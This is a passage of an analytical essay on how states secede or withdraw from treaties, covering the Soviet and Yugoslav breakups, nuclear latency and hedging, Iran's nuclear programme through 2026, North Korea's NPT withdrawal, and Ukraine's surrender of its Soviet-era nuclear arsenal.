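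The Soviet constitution gave its republics a right to secede, but an April 1990 law made this difficult by requiring a two-thirds vote in a referendum and a transition of up to five years. Lithuania, which had almost no armed forces, had declared independence the month before. The Soviet government first imposed an economic blockade, then in January 1991 sent troops who killed 14 people in Vilnius. Crowds surrounded the Lithuanian parliament, and the troops did not storm it. The Soviet Union recognized the independence of the three Baltic republics that September, after a failed coup in Moscow, and broke up in December. Some republics had Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil, but they did not control these weapons or need them to leave.

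Russia, under Boris Yeltsin, helped to dissolve the union even though about 25 million ethnic Russians lived in the other republics. A large minority across the border therefore does not make war inevitable, and much depends on whether leaders choose to fight over it. Russia was much less tolerant of secession by Chechnya, which lay within its own borders. The Chechens had obtained large stocks of former Soviet weapons, and when Russia invaded in 1994 they inflicted enough losses to make it withdraw two years later. They suffered terribly in the fighting and kept their independence for only a few years, because Russia invaded again in 1999 and regained control.

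In *Subversive Institutions* (1999), the political scientist Valerie Bunce argues that communist federalism helped to destroy Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union because it gave nations their own territories, governments and political elites. She attributes the violence in Yugoslavia to three features that set it apart: an unusually weak centre, a dominant republic (Serbia) with strong institutions of its own, and an army deeply involved in domestic politics. On this view, the Territorial Defence was one part of a decentralized system, so it is hard to say how much its weapons contributed on their own. Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union had similar federal institutions but no comparable republican forces, and their republics also left.

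This comparison is evidence against the view that members must be armed to leave. It is weaker evidence against the claim that arms help when the centre resists, because in both cases the dominant republic had decided not to hold the state together by force. A member joining a global authority cannot know whether the centre would resist its departure fifty years later.

### Regional governments and secession

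Research covering many countries supports Bunce's emphasis on institutions. In *Where Nation-States Come From* (2007), Philip Roeder finds that most new states of the twentieth century had been what he calls segment-states, territories with their own people and government inside a larger state. The leaders of such a territory can promote one national cause, silence rivals and bargain with the centre, all of which are much harder for a movement without a government.

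In *Lost Autonomy, Nationalism and Separatism* (2015), David Siroky and John Cuffe find that groups that have lost their autonomy are the most likely to seek secession. A group that has autonomy can organize a secession but may be content to stay, while a group that has never had it may want to leave but be unable to organize. A group that has lost it often has both a grievance and some of its old networks. Slovenia only partly fits this pattern because it still had its government, but the order of May 1990 took back one important power and left the networks intact.

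In *Political Exclusion, Lost Autonomy, and Escalating Conflict over Self-Determination* (2021), Micha Germann and Nicholas Sambanis study separately how peaceful separatist movements begin and how they turn violent. They find that different grievances matter more at different stages. A policy that prevents separatist demands may therefore do little to stop existing demands from leading to war.

These studies are better evidence about autonomy than about weapons, because regions with their own forces usually also have their own parliaments, taxes and police, and the effects are hard to separate statistically. Governments may also grant autonomy mainly to regions that already want to leave, which would make autonomy look more dangerous than it is.

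States that joined a global authority would already have governments, borders and tax offices, so even without armies they could organize a departure better than most separatist movements can. The authority would also have to be careful about taking back powers it had left to them. If it decided twenty years later that their reserve forces were too large and ordered them to hand over the weapons, members that had no plans to leave might start making them.

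## Nuclear latency: leverage, deterrence and the risk of attack

Slovenia's reservists had rifles they could fire on the first day of the war, whereas a country with nuclear latency has only the plants, materials and people to make a weapon later. That ability may still help its government win concessions or discourage an attack, but it may also provoke one before any weapon exists. About thirty countries have been in this position at some time, so there is more evidence about nuclear latency than about reserve armies.

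### Civil plants and breakout time

Getting the nuclear material is usually the hardest part of making a bomb. A country with an enrichment plant, or a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, has shortened its breakout time even if it wanted only fuel for its power stations. A country that runs its reactors on imported fuel is much further from a weapon.

Governments can have good civil reasons for wanting enrichment plants. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. Some countries are therefore considering plants of their own in case supplies fail, and these plants would also insure them against a military threat.

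Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, thinks that some latency will always exist. In *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* (2024), he argues that other states worry mainly about who governs a country and how close it is to a weapon.

The law on latency is also disputed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids most members to have nuclear weapons but gives them an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Iran says this includes a right to enrich uranium. Ford rejects that reading and thinks it has made the problem of latency much worse.

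### Hedging

A country can become latent unintentionally through its energy policy, but hedging is deliberate. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), the Israeli analyst Ariel Levite defined hedging as a strategy of keeping, or appearing to keep, a realistic option to build nuclear weapons within several weeks to a few years. Appearances matter because other governments respond to what they believe a country could do.

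The political scientist Vipin Narang sorts hedgers by their circumstances in *Seeking the Bomb* (2022). A technical hedger faces no acute threat and has its nuclear plants mainly for other reasons. An insurance hedger faces a threat but has a powerful ally, and would build a weapon if the ally abandoned it or the threat grew. Japan is the usual example. A hard hedger faces a threat without such an ally and stops short of a weapon because its leaders can't agree to build one, as happened in Sweden in the 1950s and 1960s.

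In Narang's scheme, a member of a global authority would probably start as an insurance hedger, with the authority as its protector. If the authority turned against the member, its protector would become its enemy. Narang expects a state to build in secret if it wants a weapon, has no protector and fears a preventive attack. Inspectors who had watched an open and fairly harmless reserve for decades might then have to look for a hidden programme.

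### The one-year target in the Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Obama administration aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at one year or more for at least ten years, up from an estimated two to three months before the deal. It used "breakout time" more narrowly than usual, to mean the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one weapon, excluding the further time needed to build it.

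Inspectors can't measure breakout time directly, so the negotiators turned the target into quantities inspectors could count. Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100. It reduced its stock of enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to no more than 300, and agreed to keep enrichment far below weapons grade for 15 years. US officials calculated that these limits together would produce the one-year breakout time they wanted.

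That year was meant to give the other governments time to detect a violation, negotiate and, if that failed, attack. It would also have left Iran exposed for a year if it had tried to build a weapon. Iran accepted this in exchange for economic relief, which lasted only as long as the others kept to the deal. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In July 2024 the US secretary of state estimated the breakout time at one or two weeks. Iran had kept its engineers and many of its machines, so it could rebuild its latency fairly easily once the deal broke down.

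### Article X and North Korea's withdrawal

Under Article X of the NPT, a member may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain what the events are, but nobody has to agree with its judgment or approve its departure.

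How well a notice period protects the other members depends on the leaving state's breakout time. If the state obeys the treaty until its three-month notice expires and then needs a year to produce the material for a weapon, the others have fifteen months to respond. If it needs two weeks, they have about three and a half months. A short breakout time therefore gives the state's enemies a stronger reason to attack as soon as it gives notice, or before.

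North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. It first gave notice in March 1993, after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked to inspect two undeclared sites, but suspended the notice in June with one day left to run. In January 2003, after a 1994 agreement to freeze its nuclear programme broke down, it ended the suspension and said its withdrawal would take effect the next day. The other members disagreed about whether the days that had passed in 1993 counted towards the three months, and did not formally settle North Korea's status. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

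Before it had a usable nuclear weapon, North Korea could already retaliate with great force if attacked. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing its main nuclear site, but North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces, many within range of Seoul, and a defence treaty with China. American commanders expected a new Korean war to cause enormous casualties. The artillery protected North Korea while it moved from latency to a weapon. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the 2006 test, but not for the withdrawal itself. A state without such forces or a powerful ally has the same right to withdraw under Article X, but might not survive the response if it used that right.

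Western governments have proposed at the treaty's review conferences requiring any state that leaves to return equipment it received for peaceful use. These conferences take place about every five years, and the 2026 one was due to open in New York that April. They work by consensus and cannot amend Article X. An amendment would bind only the members that ratified it, and a government thinking of leaving would have little reason to ratify one.

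### What the statistical studies find

Much of the research relies on a list of enrichment and reprocessing plants that Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) compiled in *Almost nuclear*. The documentation for one version of their dataset, *nl_1.2_df*, covers 253 plants worldwide between 1939 and 2012. Fuhrmann and Tkach find that 31 countries developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs in that period and that ten of them later acquired arsenals. They also report what they call preliminary evidence that latent countries were less likely to be targets in militarized disputes, which range from threats of force to war.

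Some countries, including the United States, built the plants because they had already decided to make weapons, so the ratio of 10 in 31 (about a third) is not the chance that a latent country will build a bomb.

Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark are more sceptical in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017). They also compare countries statistically, but find little sign that latency brings the deterrent and bargaining benefits associated with nuclear weapons, and they emphasize the pressure it can attract from other states. In *Atomic Ambiguity* (2022), which considers how the United States responds to latency, Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark argue that latency makes a country's intentions uncertain and that this uncertainty affects cooperation.

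In *Influence without Arms* (2024), Matthew Fuhrmann adds case studies and new statistics to his earlier work and again concludes that latency can deter. An attacker might fear that the victim would respond by building nuclear weapons, would finish one during a long war and use it, or secretly had one already. But he also finds that latency can cause conflict and arms races, particularly if others think a country is about to arm.

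Tristan Volpe studies bargaining in *Leveraging Latency* (2023), using cases that include North Korea and Iran. A state that wants concessions has to convince others that it will build a bomb if they refuse and won't if they agree. Volpe concludes that a state has most leverage with a middling level of technology, because with too little its threat isn't believable and with too much its promise isn't. Shortening its breakout time could therefore weaken a state's bargaining position.

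Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) examines cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a government attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear facilities. Governments were more likely to do either when the two countries had fought violently before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests.

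Some of these findings are compatible, since latency could prevent many minor disputes and still lead to an occasional bombing raid. But Fuhrmann and Tkach disagree with Mehta and Whitlark about whether latency deters on average, and the data may not be good enough to settle the question because countries do not acquire latency at random.

A study that starts counting disputes when an enrichment plant opens can make latency look protective even if it isn't. Suppose ten countries start building plants, and enemies bomb three of the plants or frighten their owners into stopping. The seven countries that finish have the least dangerous enemies, so they will probably have fewer disputes later, even if the plants protect nobody. Latency can also look more dangerous than it is, because a country may seek it when it already expects trouble. Comparing each country before and after it became latent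 helps only partly, because its relations with its enemies may have been changing at the same time. There are also very few attacks on nuclear plants to study, and the data in both *Almost nuclear* and *Targeting Nuclear Programs* end before the largest ones.

### Iran from 2024 to 2026

In December 2024 Ford suggested that Iran's latency had "at least somewhat" deterred President Biden, citing Biden's opposition to an Israeli strike on Iran's nuclear sites. Latency did not protect Iran from attack six months later. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations to the agency. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

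In March, US intelligence had judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel's government said it could not wait until Iran had one. This closely resembles Powell's account of war as a commitment problem. Iran's capability would have protected it much better later than it did in June, and Israel did not trust any promise about what Iran would do then. Iran's latency was enough to alarm Israel, but Iran could not yet use it to retaliate, and the missiles and allies it could use were not enough to deter the attack.

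Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reports that the strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and that the Assembly of Experts, a clerical body, elected Mojtaba Khamenei on 8 March to replace him. *The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, argues that attacks on nuclear sites in an NPT member state have severely damaged the treaty's legitimacy.

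The June 2025 strikes on Iran did great damage to its nuclear plants but left other governments knowing less about its nuclear material. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, and that Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was 440.9 kilograms. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) notes that this figure dates from 13 June 2025 and that the agency cannot establish where the material is now. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports that in October 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the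 damaged sites. Iran has probably lost most of its ability to enrich uranium for now, but it still has people who know how and may still have the stock.

Iran says that inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens it militarily, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material since June 2025* (2026). Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this refusal even if Iran had no weapons programme to hide, but Iran would also have reason to refuse if it had one. The United States and its allies therefore can't learn much from the refusal, and they have more reason to assume that Iran is hiding a programme.

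The bombing has also strengthened calls for Iran to leave the NPT. In March 2026 members of parliament introduced a bill to withdraw. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts called a review of membership an "unavoidable necessity", although the supreme leader would have the final say, according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). On 23 November the head of parliament's national security committee said that members were ready to pass the bill urgently, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026). At the start of November the foreign minister had said that Iran was keeping its treaty commitments. Khatiri's *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026) also quotes a committee member who warned that leaving could suggest Iran was moving towards nuclear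 weapons and lead other countries to act against it.

In *Is there a nuclear world order?*, Hautecouverture (2026) thinks that Iran will have to either accept the dismantling of its nuclear programme or leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and build a weapon. He considers the second course unrealistic because Iran is militarily weaker than its enemies and has little outside support. Article X would let Iran leave lawfully, but Iran would have to wait out three months' notice and then rebuild its plants, all with American forces nearby.

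In the meantime, Iran relies for protection on its position beside the Strait of Hormuz and on conventional weapons, which it can use at once. The United States is blockading Iran's ports, and on 1 December 2026 the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Baqer Qalibaf, said that Iran must raise the cost of the blockade until continuing it "no longer yields any benefit" (Global Times, *Iran to take action if US refrains from ending blockade, accepting conditions*, 2026). This is close to a definition of the exit threshold. Qalibaf threatened that if Iran could not export oil from the Gulf, nobody else would.

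### Japan, South Korea and Europe

Japan has tonnes of separated plutonium, an enrichment plant and advanced rockets, but nobody has bombed its nuclear plants. It accepts IAEA inspections and has been an ally of the United States since the 1950s. Ford suggests that Japan's latency may be useful if it makes China more cautious, though he offers this as a hope, without direct evidence. Most Japanese people still support their country's policy of not producing, possessing or hosting nuclear weapons, according to MP-IDSA, but some influential figures want to review it.

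South Korea has much stronger public support for a nuclear arsenal but a longer breakout time, because it has no enrichment or reprocessing plant. The United States is largely responsible for the lack of plants. In the mid-1970s, when South Korea was secretly pursuing a weapon, the United States put heavy pressure on it to give up a reprocessing plant it was buying from France. More recently the United States has relaxed its position. According to MP-IDSA, President Trump has approved a South Korean nuclear-powered submarine and offered to supply its fuel, while the Pentagon wants South Korea to take the main responsibility for its own defence. In November 2025 the two governments announced American support for a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. If that process succeeds, South Korea could become an insurance hedger much like Japan, at a time when it has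 more reason to doubt the United States as an ally.

European governments have similar doubts about the United States, and Russia has invaded Ukraine, which gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil in the 1990s. So far, European governments have mostly looked for another protector. Under a French policy announced on 2 March 2026, Germany, Poland, Sweden and four other countries would host French aircraft on nuclear deterrent missions, according to MP-IDSA. France and Germany have also set up a joint nuclear steering group, and German conventional forces will take part in French nuclear exercises. France keeps control of the aircraft and decides whether to use them, so the host countries don't gain a weapon of their own. The arrangement might help protect a host against Russia, but it wouldn't help the host in a dispute with France.

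### Alliance, hostility or breakout time

Breakout time alone does a poor job of explaining which countries' enemies attack them, as a few cases show.

| Country | Distance from a weapon | Protection from a great power | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Short | American alliance | Others tolerate its plants |
| Brazil | Moderate | No explicit nuclear guarantee | Others tolerate its plants |
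| North Korea, 1994 | Fairly short | Chinese alliance | The US considered an attack, then negotiated |
| Iraq, 1981 | Long | None willing to fight for it | Israel bombed its reactor |
| Syria, 2007 | Long | None willing to fight for it | Israel bombed its reactor |
| Iran, 2025 | Very short, for the material | None willing to fight for it | Israel and the US bombed its plants |

Iraq and Syria were years away from a weapon when Israel bombed them, while Japan has lived safely with a short breakout time for decades. A willing protector fits the cases better, but not perfectly, since Brazil enriches uranium without an American nuclear guarantee and nobody threatens it. Brazil's safety is probably due to its lack of powerful enemies. Hostility between a latent country and a stronger state seems to be the main cause of attacks, as Fuhrmann and Kreps found, and an alliance can stop that hostility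 from turning into one. (Six cases chosen for contrast cannot prove this, and alliances and friendly relations usually go together.)

Breakout time probably affects when an enemy attacks more than whether it attacks. Israel had been hostile to Iran's government for decades, but it attacked when Iran had more highly enriched uranium than ever before. If Japan's relations with the United States broke down, people would care much more about its plutonium.

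An alliance with a great power also restrains the country it protects. Ford points out that the leaders of the Cold War alliances had a motive and the means to stop their latent allies from building weapons, as the United States did with South Korea. Other countries could tolerate an ally's plants partly because they expected its protector to restrain that ally. Ford worries that looser alliances now make this restraint harder, and that frightened democracies may want latency or weapons of their own. He thinks the best available answer is to deter both the most dangerous hedgers and the aggressors whose threats make other countries want to hedge. He does not believe that mutual latency would keep the peace in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons.

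Under a universal authority, the body that protects a member would also inspect its plants and command the forces that might attack them. While relations were good, the member's position would be much like Japan's, and its enrichment plant might worry nobody for fifty years. If the member then gave notice to leave, it would lose its protector, and the council would now see the same plant as a possible source of weapons outside its control.

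## Ukraine's surrender of nuclear weapons for written assurances

Unlike a country with only the means to build nuclear weapons, Ukraine had thousands of finished ones on its territory when it became independent in 1991, but it could not launch them. By 1996 it had given them all up in return for reactor fuel, money and a written promise from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022, many people concluded that Ukraine should have kept the weapons.

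### The arsenal and who could launch it

The Soviet collapse left Ukraine with the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world, after those of Russia and the United States.

| Weapons in Ukraine, 1991 | Number | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| SS-19 long-range missiles | 130 | 780 |
| SS-24 long-range missiles | 46 | 460 |
| Long-range bombers | 44 | About 660 to 1,070 |
| Tactical weapons, for battlefield use | Uncertain | About 2,500 to 2,900 |

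The missile figures are firm, but sources count the bombers' weapons differently. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011) puts the total of long-range warheads at about 1,900. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) lists 1,240 on the missiles and 1,068 nuclear-armed cruise missiles for the bombers, about 2,300 in total.

Ukraine had physical custody of these weapons, but Moscow kept the authority to launch them. In December 1991 the former Soviet republics put the long-range weapons under a joint command. Sinovets and Budjeryn, who worked from Ukrainian and American archives, found that only Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, and the joint commander, Marshal Shaposhnikov, could authorize a launch. They were supposed to consult the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan over a special telephone line, but Yeltsin allegedly signed a secret decree that let him skip the consultation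 in an emergency.

In April 1992 Ukraine claimed "administrative control" of the nuclear missiles on its territory. The soldiers who guarded and maintained the missiles joined the Ukrainian army, but they still took their launch orders from Moscow. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted a device that could block a launch, but the head of a Ukrainian firm that made missile guidance systems told him Ukraine could not install it without Russian cooperation. Kravchuk settled for a procedure in which the general commanding the missiles would consult him before obeying Moscow, so his veto depended on that general's loyalty.

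Pifer gives Ukraine a stronger position, reporting that both governments said neither could launch the missiles alone. According to the official American history, quoted by the Cato Institute, nobody denied that launch authority "remained in Moscow". On either account, Ukraine could not have fired the missiles at Russia.

### What independent control would have required

Ukraine could probably have taken control of some of the weapons in time. It had built the SS-24 missiles and made important parts of the Soviet command system, and estimates from the period said that taking control would require six to 18 months. But the newer SS-24s were unsuitable for deterring Russia because their minimum range was too long to hit targets in European Russia. The older SS-19s could have threatened Moscow but were due to wear out in 1998.

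Ukraine would have found it harder to keep an arsenal than to seize one. According to Pifer, the warheads needed delicate maintenance and would last no more than 10 to 15 years, and Ukraine had no factory to replace them. In mid-1993 Ukraine's space agency estimated that the country could build its own control system, an enrichment plant and a warhead factory for $3 billion. The foreign ministry expected that recycling nuclear material would cost another $400–500 million a year once the warheads began to expire. A country with a healthy economy might have afforded this, but Ukraine's economy was collapsing. The space agency's estimate may also have been too low, as early estimates for such projects often are.

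Ukrainian officials also expected sanctions and diplomatic isolation. Russia could have cut off the fuel it supplied for the nuclear power stations that provided about 30% of Ukraine's energy.

Soon after independence, officers from the missile force spent a day with foreign and defence ministry officials considering what a Ukrainian nuclear force would involve. They concluded that the technical problems would be daunting, the cost would run to billions of dollars, and the force would bring no clear benefit in dealing with Moscow. Pifer suggests that the government kept this review quiet because publishing it would have weakened Ukraine's bargaining position.

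A cheaper option was to keep the missiles under Russian command. A Russian deputy defence minister offered this as late as 1994, and some Ukrainian generals liked the idea. The foreign ministry blocked it because it would have meant a close military alliance with Russia, which would have taken away some of the independence Ukraine had just won.

### From Lisbon to Budapest

Ukraine gave up its tactical weapons first and with few conditions. In December 1991 it had agreed to send them to Russia by July 1992. Kravchuk stopped the transfers for several weeks in early 1992, saying he could not be sure Russia was destroying the warheads. Russia agreed to let Ukrainians watch the dismantling, and the last tactical weapons left Ukraine in May.

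By then the two countries were quarrelling over Crimea and the Soviet Black Sea Fleet, which was based there. Ukraine's parliament first asked for security guarantees in April 1992. The negotiations over the long-range weapons then produced three main agreements.

The Lisbon Protocol of May 1992 made Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan parties to START I, the US-Soviet treaty on reducing long-range nuclear weapons. In return, they promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Ukraine's parliament ratified START I in November 1993 but rejected that promise. It accepted the removal of only 42% of the warheads and made removal of the rest conditional on security guarantees and compensation.

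The Trilateral Statement, which Kravchuk, Yeltsin and President Clinton signed in January 1994, met most of these demands. Ukraine agreed to send all its warheads to Russia. According to Middle East Transparent, Russia would simultaneously deliver fuel for Ukrainian power stations to compensate Ukraine for the uranium in the warheads. Parliament then dropped its conditions on START. In November it approved joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but, according to OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*, the law took effect only once the nuclear powers had put their security guarantees into a legal document.

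That document was the Budapest Memorandum, which Ukraine signed with Russia, the United States and Britain on 5 December 1994. France and China gave similar assurances separately. The last warhead left Ukraine by June 1996. In exchange, Ukraine received:

- reactor fuel, as compensation for the uranium
- American money and equipment for dismantling missiles, silos and bombers
- written security assurances
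- normal relations with Western countries, including a partnership with NATO from 1997 and some of the largest American aid payments in the world.

Ukraine did not destroy all the missiles and bombers that had carried the warheads. According to Pifer, Russia acquired some of the SS-19 missiles and bombers in the late 1990s, usually by cancelling Ukrainian debts. Under a 1999 deal, Russia received eleven bombers and about 575 cruise missiles in exchange for cancelling $285 million of gas debt. Russia has since used bombers of the same types to attack Ukrainian cities, and Ukrainian military intelligence says some of the missiles Russia fired were ones Ukraine had handed over. A disarming state has good reason to insist that its weapons be destroyed, even if a neighbour would pay for them.

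### Why assurances were not a guarantee

The Budapest text, *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), has six points. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to:

1. respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders
2. refrain from threatening or using force against it
3. refrain from using economic pressure to gain advantages over it
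4. seek immediate help for it from the UN Security Council if it faced aggression involving nuclear weapons
5. refrain from using nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state
6. consult one another and Ukraine if questions arose about these commitments.

The Budapest Memorandum does not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. Its only promise of help, in the fourth point, applies only if nuclear weapons are involved, and it sends the matter to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The first five points also "reaffirm" commitments mostly from the UN Charter and earlier agreements, so Ukraine gained little new legal protection.

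The English text uses the word "assurances", but the equally valid Russian and Ukrainian texts use words that normally mean "guarantees". American officials reserved the English word "guarantee" for commitments to defend allies. The duties are the same in every language, but many Ukrainians understandably thought they had been promised more.

When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine asked for consultations, but Russia's foreign minister did not attend. President Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state, to which Russia had made no binding promises. This argument is legally weak because a change of government does not normally cancel a country's treaties, but the memorandum gave no court the power to reject it. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and later sent large amounts of weapons. This was more than they had promised in 1994, but they did not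 fight for Ukraine.

### The 1993 argument over a Ukrainian deterrent

In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993), John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, foresaw much of this. He argued that Russia and Ukraine were likely to come into conflict over Crimea, the fleet and their mixed populations. Russia had about three times Ukraine's potential military strength by his estimate, so he thought Ukraine's army would eventually lose. He did not expect any Western country to offer a meaningful guarantee, so he saw nuclear weapons as the only remaining option and wanted the United States to quietly help Ukraine develop a deterrent.

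Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine could still retaliate after a Russian first strike. If a surprise attack destroyed all Ukraine's bombers and 90% of its 176 long-range missiles, the remaining 18 missiles would carry 128 warheads, and he calculated that Russia would be devastated if only a tenth of these reached its cities. The calculation assumes that Ukraine could launch the surviving missiles, which it could not do in 1993. He thought Russia would not attack because it would be unsure whether Ukraine could launch them, and that Ukraine's large conventional army and the danger of fallout would make Russia more cautious.

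Steven Miller replied to Mearsheimer in *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993). He took seriously the claims that nuclear weapons would keep the peace and protect Ukraine, but rejected both. He argued that a new arsenal would be vulnerable, make Russia more hostile and deprive Ukraine of the Western support it badly needed. He also thought nuclear threats would be of little use in the disputes Ukraine was most likely to face, such as unrest in Crimea.

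Ukrainian politicians seem to have preferred Mearsheimer's article to Miller's. An organization gave parliament translations of both, and the next day members asked for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's and none of Miller's. But Mearsheimer was wrong to think that Ukraine would inevitably keep its weapons, and many others made the same mistake. TIME reported that there no longer seemed to be much doubt that Ukraine would keep them.

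Sinovets and Budjeryn explain Ukraine's choice by how its leaders saw the weapons. They valued them as property and as a way to get Washington's attention, but hardly ever discussed using them to deter Russia. Kravchuk was appalled when he thought about what firing one would mean, perhaps at a nuclear power station. A foreign ministry memo listed deterrence last among the benefits of keeping the weapons. Few Ukrainians may have had practice in thinking about deterrence. In Just Security's *Ukraine’s Ironclad Security Is Inseparable from Peace*, a veteran of Cold War arms talks recalls seeing only one Ukrainian official on the Soviet side.

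This explanation is plausible, but the leaders' choice also made sense without it. Mariana Budjeryn's *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) puts more weight on the consequences Ukraine expected from keeping the weapons. A reviewer quoted in New Kontinent's *Nukes Aren’t the Answer for Ukraine* concludes from the book that Ukraine had no serious option of keeping them without becoming isolated, and that an independent programme would have been prohibitively expensive. According to the 2017 study, Ukraine started with far more technology than India, Pakistan or North Korea, all of which built weapons despite poverty and foreign pressure. Ukraine could probably have done the same, but only by accepting hardships its leaders had good reason to avoid.

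### Would the weapons have prevented the invasions?

By 2022, the warheads Ukraine held in 1991 would have been long past their service life. To keep a working arsenal, Ukraine would have had to build a nuclear industry during the depression of the 1990s and pay for it through about thirty years of changing governments. People who say that Ukraine should have kept its weapons often overlook this and imagine the arsenal of 1991 facing the Russian army of 2022.

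Ukraine would also have had to get through the first 18 months or so without a war. Russia would have seen a neighbour about to gain a great deal of power quickly, and in Powell's model a preventive attack is most likely in that situation. Russia did not attack in 1993, when, according to unconfirmed reports, its military and the CIA detected Ukrainian attempts to interfere with the command system. But Ukraine was still promising to disarm, so Russia had a good reason to wait.

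A full invasion in the 1990s seems fairly unlikely. Russia's army was in poor condition and soon lost a war in Chechnya, which is far smaller than Ukraine. Russia could have cut off gas and reactor fuel, refused to maintain the warheads and encouraged separatism in Crimea, all of which would have been cheaper and less dangerous than invading. Ukraine might have given way to this pressure, particularly if the West was also applying pressure.

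Western governments would almost certainly have isolated a nuclear Ukraine at first. Some officials in the first Bush administration thought it might be a useful check on Russia, but Secretary of State James Baker wanted only one nuclear power to emerge from the Soviet Union, and nobody in the government challenged him. Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* credits the 1994 agreement with sparing Ukraine the pariah status of Iran and North Korea. The isolation might not have lasted, since the United States lifted most of its nuclear sanctions on India and Pakistan within a few years of their 1998 tests. But Ukraine had fewer friends than India and would have needed help most in those first few years.

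If Ukraine had got through all this with a working arsenal, those weapons might well have prevented the 2022 invasion, which threatened the survival of the state. They are less likely to have prevented the seizure of Crimea in 2014. Russia used soldiers without insignia, met little armed resistance and finished within weeks, and a Ukrainian threat to destroy Moscow over the peninsula would have been hard to believe. National Security Journal similarly argues that if Ukraine had an arsenal in the future, its government would have to decide whether saving territory was worth the risk of annihilation.

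Nuclear weapons do not reliably protect the countries that have them. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) notes that Ukraine has destroyed some of Russia's nuclear forces. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, probably because the damage, though embarrassing, did not threaten its survival.

On balance, the claim that keeping the weapons would have prevented both invasions is weak. It is reasonable to think that Ukraine, had it somehow become a secure nuclear power, would probably not have been invaded in 2022. But the attempt to become one could have failed or caused an earlier crisis, and nobody can estimate that chance with much confidence.

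### Belarus and Kazakhstan

Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up Soviet nuclear weapons and received almost identical memorandums in Budapest on the same day. *Nuclear Weapons and Ukraine* observes that people rarely ask whether those two countries should have kept their arsenals. Looking only at the country that Russia invaded makes disarmament seem more dangerous than it was.

| Country | Long-range weapons in 1991 | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Later relations with Russia |
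|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | 81 single-warhead missiles | 1993 | Close ally, with Russian troops and nuclear weapons on its soil |
| Kazakhstan | 104 missiles with up to ten warheads each, 40 bombers | 1994 | Partner that also trades widely with China and the West |
| Ukraine | 176 missiles, 44 bombers | 1994 | Invaded in 2014 and 2022 |

Kazakhstan is the more useful comparison, because it has a long border with Russia and a large ethnic Russian minority, much as Ukraine did. It considered keeping some weapons in early 1992 but had dropped the idea by May. Russia has not attacked it in more than thirty years. Russian troops entered in January 2022 at the government's invitation to help put down riots, and they left within weeks.

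Disarmament therefore can't explain the invasion of Ukraine by itself. Ukraine had turned towards the European Union and NATO, while Belarus and Kazakhstan stayed in a Russian-led alliance. A supporter of retained capability could fairly reply that a state that avoids attack by never displeasing its former centre has only part of the independence it sought by leaving. Belarus has kept its borders but depends heavily on Moscow, and its government might not be free to choose another course.

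### Leaving and staying out

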